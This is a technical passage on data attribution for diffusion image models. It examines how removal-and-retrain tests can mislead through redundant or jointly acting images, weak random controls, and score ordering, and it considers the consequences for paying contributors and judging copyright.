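A set of images can pass the test even if most of them have no effect on the generated image. Suppose an attribution method selects 1,000 of 100,000 photographs, and 50 of them are responsible for the whole effect. Deleting all 1,000 lowers the similarity to the original from 0.90 to 0.60, and so would deleting only those 50. Deleting 1,000 photographs at random removes an average of only 0.5 of the 50, so the method passes easily even though 95 percent of its list is irrelevant.

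On ArtBench-10, MUCS and DAS each select about 1,000 training images for each generated picture. The two lists have only about 325 images in common, yet both methods clearly beat random removal in the tests by Serrà and colleagues. The shared images may cause most of the effect, in which case the other two thirds of each list could contribute little or nothing. Or the picture may depend on several different sets of images, so that removing any one set is enough to change it. Retraining with only the shared images removed would help to decide between these explanations.

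On MS-COCO, removing the first 500 images on AbU's list changes the loss a third as much as removing all 4,000, measured from the random baseline. This doesn't show that each of the 500 contributes. Dai and Gifford found that single images lose influence as the dataset grows, which suggests that many individual effects would be too small to detect, though not necessarily zero.

### Images that matter only together

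The opposite problem arises when removing images one at a time has no effect but removing them together does. Suppose the dataset contains two nearly identical photographs of the bus. Deleting either one leaves the similarity at 0.90, the same as after random removal, so each photograph has a measured effect of zero. Deleting both lowers the similarity to 0.50.

Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. A standard example is a house that burns down when two fires reach it at once, each large enough to destroy it. Under the "but for" test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither fire counts as a cause of the house burning down.

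An alternative is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both photographs are causes by this test, because either one is enough to produce the bus when the other is absent, and removing both makes the bus disappear. The NESS test can count very many images as causes, though. If the model needs any 100 of 1,000 bus photographs, each of the 1,000 is necessary to some sufficient group of 100. The NESS test then counts all 1,000 as causes, while the "but for" test counts none.

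A removal test can detect the joint effect of two near-duplicates if it deletes both. It will often delete both, since most attribution methods give nearly identical images similar scores. Joint effects are harder to detect when the images are interchangeable but don't look alike, or when the group is larger than the number of images the test removes.

Linear regression shows how far individual effects can mislead even when they are exact. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from a formula for the effect of deleting a set $S$ of data points on a fitted slope $\hat\beta$. For a line through the origin, it is

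$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the vertical distance of point $i$ from the fitted line. Take four points: A at (1, 3), B and C both at (2, 0.9), and D at (1, −6.6). The fitted slope is exactly 0. An analyst who wants to lower it as much as possible has these options:

| Points deleted | Numerator | Denominator | Fall in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
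| A | 3.0 | 9 | 0.33 |
| B or C | 1.8 | 6 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 4.8 | 5 | 0.96 |
| B and C | 3.6 | 2 | 1.80 |

A is the best single point to delete, but the best pair is B and C. Deleting both has six times the effect of deleting either one, because it removes most of the data that kept the slope from changing. Hu and colleagues improved their selections by recalculating the scores after every deletion, but that doesn't help here because the analyst would delete A first and could never reach the best pair. Konrad and Kuschnig give a similar example with five points, in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three.

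Trying every set is rarely possible. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that, at a microsecond per set, checking all sets of 10 out of 100 points would take about 200 days, and checking all sets of 11 would take about four and a half years.

For regression, they offer a shortcut that is guaranteed to find the best set. It starts with a guess $\eta$ at the largest possible fall in the slope, scores every point by $x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2$, and selects the $k$ highest. The fall from removing those points becomes the next guess. In the example above, $\eta=0$ selects A and one of the twins, for a fall of 0.96. Then $\eta=0.96$ selects B and C, and another round selects them again. The guarantee relies on the effect being a ratio of two sums, and there is no reason to expect that of a diffusion model. A list of images that passes a removal test is therefore influential, but another list of the same size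 may be much more so.

### The order and size of the scores

Passing the test is also weak evidence that the scores within the list are accurate. Suppose four images have true effects of 6, 5, 4 and 3, the effects add up, and the test deletes each method's two highest-scored images. Method A selects the first two images but scores them 1 and 100. Method B correctly scores the first and third images at 6 and 4 but misses the second. A's deletions have a total effect of 11 and B's a total of 10, so A does better even though it ranks its two images in the wrong order and its scores are far from the true effects.

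TID normalizes gradients, which discards their magnitudes. When Liu and colleagues restored the magnitudes, TID's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.783. TIDE learns only TID's rankings, with the most weight on the top of each ranking. A TIDE score twice as high as another is therefore not evidence of twice the influence.

Deleting the top 2 percent of images also can't establish which method is right about the lowest-ranked ones. Liu and colleagues show one example per dataset, in which TID and TIDE give their lowest ranks to images with little visual content, such as dim night scenes on MS-COCO and sparse line drawings on ArtBench-10. For a generated car on CIFAR-10, DAS's lowest-ranked images still include cars.

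### Whether random removal is too weak a control

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 photographs show buses. Deleting 1,000 photographs at random removes about 20 buses, while an attribution method may remove 1,000. If deleting any 1,000 buses would have changed the picture just as much, the method passes the test even though a search for the word "bus" would have worked as well. Serrà and colleagues explain the removal effect by saying that the deletion empties the region around the target, and deleting any large cluster of similar images would thin that region. A *matched control*, which deletes images that share some property with the attributed ones, is a stricter comparison than random deletion.

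Some of the baselines in the published experiments can serve as matched controls. One is selection by class or caption similarity, which had average AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.63 in the pooled tests of Serrà and colleagues. ArtBench-10 is the easiest case to interpret, because the model receives the style as an input. All 5,000 or so images in the target's style tie for the highest similarity, and the method has to choose 1,000 of them.

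The choice among tied images appears to be random. Two targets share a style about one time in ten, and two random selections of 1,000 from the same 5,000 images share 20 percent on average, so random choice would give an average overlap between lists of 2 percent. Serrà and colleagues report 1.9 percent. The baseline is then almost exactly a random selection from the right style, which is the control one would want.

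The class baseline also gives an estimate of how much of each other list is in the target's style. A list drawn entirely from that style would share about 20 percent of its images with the baseline. The actual overlap is 16.2 percent for DAS, 13.4 for D-TRAK and 10.3 for MUCS, which suggests that about 81, 67 and 52 percent of their selections are in the target's style. MUCS selects only about half as many images from that style as the baseline does, yet its AUC is 0.843, compared with 0.549 for the baseline. The removal of images in the target's style therefore can't be the main reason MUCS succeeds.

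However, the class baseline is a mild control. When its list is pooled with those for the other 19 targets, it deletes about 45 percent of the images in the target's style on average, compared with 33 percent under random removal. It also doesn't account for differences between images of the same style. The CLIP and DINO baselines are closer comparisons because they delete the images that most resemble the particular target, and their average AUCs reach about 0.73 on MS-COCO. Serrà and colleagues also combined the CLIP, DINO and class or caption rankings. The combination had an average AUC of 0.605 on CIFAR-10, 0.709 on ArtBench-10 and 0.755 on MS-COCO.

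All of these AUCs use random removal as the reference. If the similarity scores are normally distributed with equal spread, one can estimate the AUC of a method against a matched control directly:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{matched}}\approx\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{method}})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{control}})\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the strongest similarity baseline on each dataset as the control, the estimated AUC for MUCS is 0.80 on CIFAR-10, 0.68 on ArtBench-10 and 0.50 on MS-COCO. MUCS captures something that similarity misses on the first two datasets, but the average over the four measures shows no sign of this on MS-COCO. TID does slightly better on MS-COCO, with an estimated AUC of 0.57 against DINO similarity in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

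The result is less stark in the single-target experiments on MS-COCO, where DINO similarity, which doesn't use the generator, produces most but not all of the effect that AbU does. Deleting the 500 images selected by DINO similarity raises the loss by 0.0013 more than deleting 500 random images, about 62 percent of the corresponding increase for AbU. With 4,000 deletions, the share is 73 percent.

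An image that looks like the generated image may also have influenced it. A control that removes similar-looking images can therefore subtract some real influence, along with the general effect of leaving fewer such images in the training set. If removing the attributed images has only a slightly larger effect than this control, the method is little better than visual similarity at finding influential images, but the images it selected may still have influenced the output.

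### Whether other pictures change too

Removing the attributed images could also change the target by damaging the model in general. For single-target removal, Wang and colleagues' check is good evidence against this, because images generated from unrelated captions changed no more than they did after random images were removed.

Damage to closely related pictures is harder to rule out. Raising the number of deletions from 500 to 4,000 increased the squared pixel error by 0.006 for the target and 0.007 for pictures from similar captions, so by this measure the extra deletions changed both about equally. The comparison is rough because the target's figures have standard errors of 0.004, and CLIP similarity gives a different result, falling by 0.11 for the targets but only 0.03 for pictures from similar captions. Still, the larger list seems to contain many images that affect buses in general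 rather than this bus in particular.

### What it means when nothing changes

If the picture changes no more than it does after random removal, the method may have identified the wrong images, or the training set may contain redundant ones. Suppose again that the model needs any 100 of 1,000 bus photographs. Deleting 900 of them has no effect, because 100 remain, but deleting 901 makes the bus disappear. A method limited to 900 images could therefore identify only genuine sources and still score no better than chance.

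The picture may also not depend on any small set of training images. Models trained on entirely different photographs can produce similar pictures from the same starting noise, and for such a picture even the best list of 1,000 images would fail the removal test. Or the removal may have a real effect that is smaller than the random variation between retraining runs.

Comparing methods on the same pictures can narrow down why a removal had little effect. On CIFAR-10, AbU and Forward-INF have AUCs of about 0.54, while MUCS reaches 0.897 with the same targets and the same number of images removed per target. Influential sets of that size evidently exist for many of these pictures, so the two weaker methods either missed them or found too few of their images.

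When every method does poorly, no such comparison is possible, because nobody knows the best achievable score. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that any assessment of absolute performance is approximate without true attribution scores. The AUC of 0.757 for MUCS on MS-COCO might be far from the limit or fairly close to it. Their combined ranking scored 0.801, so the limit is at least that high, but finding an upper bound would require searching all possible sets.

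In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made the model unlearn the target directly, without deleting any training data. The target's squared error rose to 0.093, compared with 0.060 after retraining without 4,000 attributed images, while unrelated pictures had an error of only 0.022. A model can therefore lose the target much more completely than it did in the removal test and still keep most of its other abilities. It is unknown whether deleting a different set of 4,000 images would do the same.

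### Credit and copyright

Liu and colleagues advise caution about using attribution estimates to pay contributors or assess copyright infringement. They write that the scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation, and that people should consider them alongside independent evidence and context. The problems above justify this caution even for a method that passes the removal test.

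Suppose a generated picture earns $10 for the people whose images made it possible. Dividing the money equally among the 1,000 images on the list would give $9.50 of it to the 950 that had no effect. Paying for each image's individual effect avoids this, but the owners of two near-duplicates would then receive nothing, because deleting either photograph alone changes nothing. Anyone could also eliminate a rival's payment by adding a copy of the rival's photograph to the dataset.

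Shapley values would give each of the two owners $5. That is more sensible if both took the photograph independently, but if one copied it from the other, the copier gets half the money, because removal effects don't show who made an image first.

Paying for whole portfolios solves part of the problem, because deleting all of a photographer's work also deletes their own near-duplicates. Copies and imitations by other people remain in the data. Murata and colleagues note that redundancy and complementarity between groups can make their effects non-additive. If the bus comes from one agency's photographs and the canal from another's, and removing either set ruins the picture, each agency can claim the full $10. If the two sets are redundant, neither agency can claim anything, because the picture survives the removal of either one.

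A removal effect doesn't measure resemblance, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether a generated picture is a copy. If a photograph appears twice in the dataset, the model could still generate a near-copy of it after one of the duplicates is deleted. Deleting 1,000 photographs could also completely change a generated picture that looked like none of them.

### Designs that would separate these explanations

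The experiments on MS-COCO used cumulative budgets, so each larger deletion included the smaller ones. Deleting separate rank bands would reveal more about the order. One model would be trained without ranks 1 to 500, another without ranks 501 to 1,000, each with the rest of the list in place. The effect should shrink from band to band if the ranking is good, whereas equal effects across all bands would mean that the order within the list is uninformative. Testing eight bands of 500 images for 110 targets would require 880 models, or about 14,000 hours at 16 hours per model.

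A matched control could draw both deletion sets from a single cluster. The experimenter would take the 2,000 training images most similar to the target, rank them with the attribution method, and compare the effect of deleting the top half with that of deleting the bottom half. Both deletions would remove the same number of images similar to the target, so any difference would have to come from the ranking within the cluster, although the experimenter should check that the top half isn't simply more similar to the target.

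To detect redundancy, the experimenter could divide the list into two parts, A and B, and retrain without A, without B and without both. If $E$ is the change beyond random removal, the interaction is

$$I=E(A\cup B)-E(A)-E(B)$$

For the two near-duplicate photographs, the individual effects are 0 and the joint effect is 0.40, so $I=0.40$. A positive value suggests redundancy. For the bus and the canal, suppose that deleting either group alone, or both together, lowers the similarity by 0.30. Then $I=-0.30$, which means the groups complement each other.

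The experimenter can also look for redundancy by deleting the whole list, returning a random tenth of it to the training set, and retraining. If the model generates the original picture again, that tenth was enough, and the other images on the list were interchangeable with it. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts for a list of 1,000 images.

| Explanation | Delete the list | Delete equally similar images not on the list | Delete a random half of the list | Delete the list, then return a random tenth |
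|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images on the list do all the work, in proportion to their number | Large change | No change | About half the change | Little recovery |
| Any 100 of the 1,000 are enough | Large change | No change | No change | Full recovery |
| Every image in the cluster contributes a little | Large change | Large change | About half the change | Little recovery |
| The picture depends on no small set | No change | No change | No change | Nothing to recover |

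Testing whether the attributed images are sufficient requires putting them back into a large dataset, because a model trained on them alone would lack everything else it needs. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers trained on subsets of 5,000-image pools from MNIST and FashionMNIST. Subsets chosen by ordinary influence scores produced worse classifiers than random subsets did, because they overrepresented some classes and left out others entirely.
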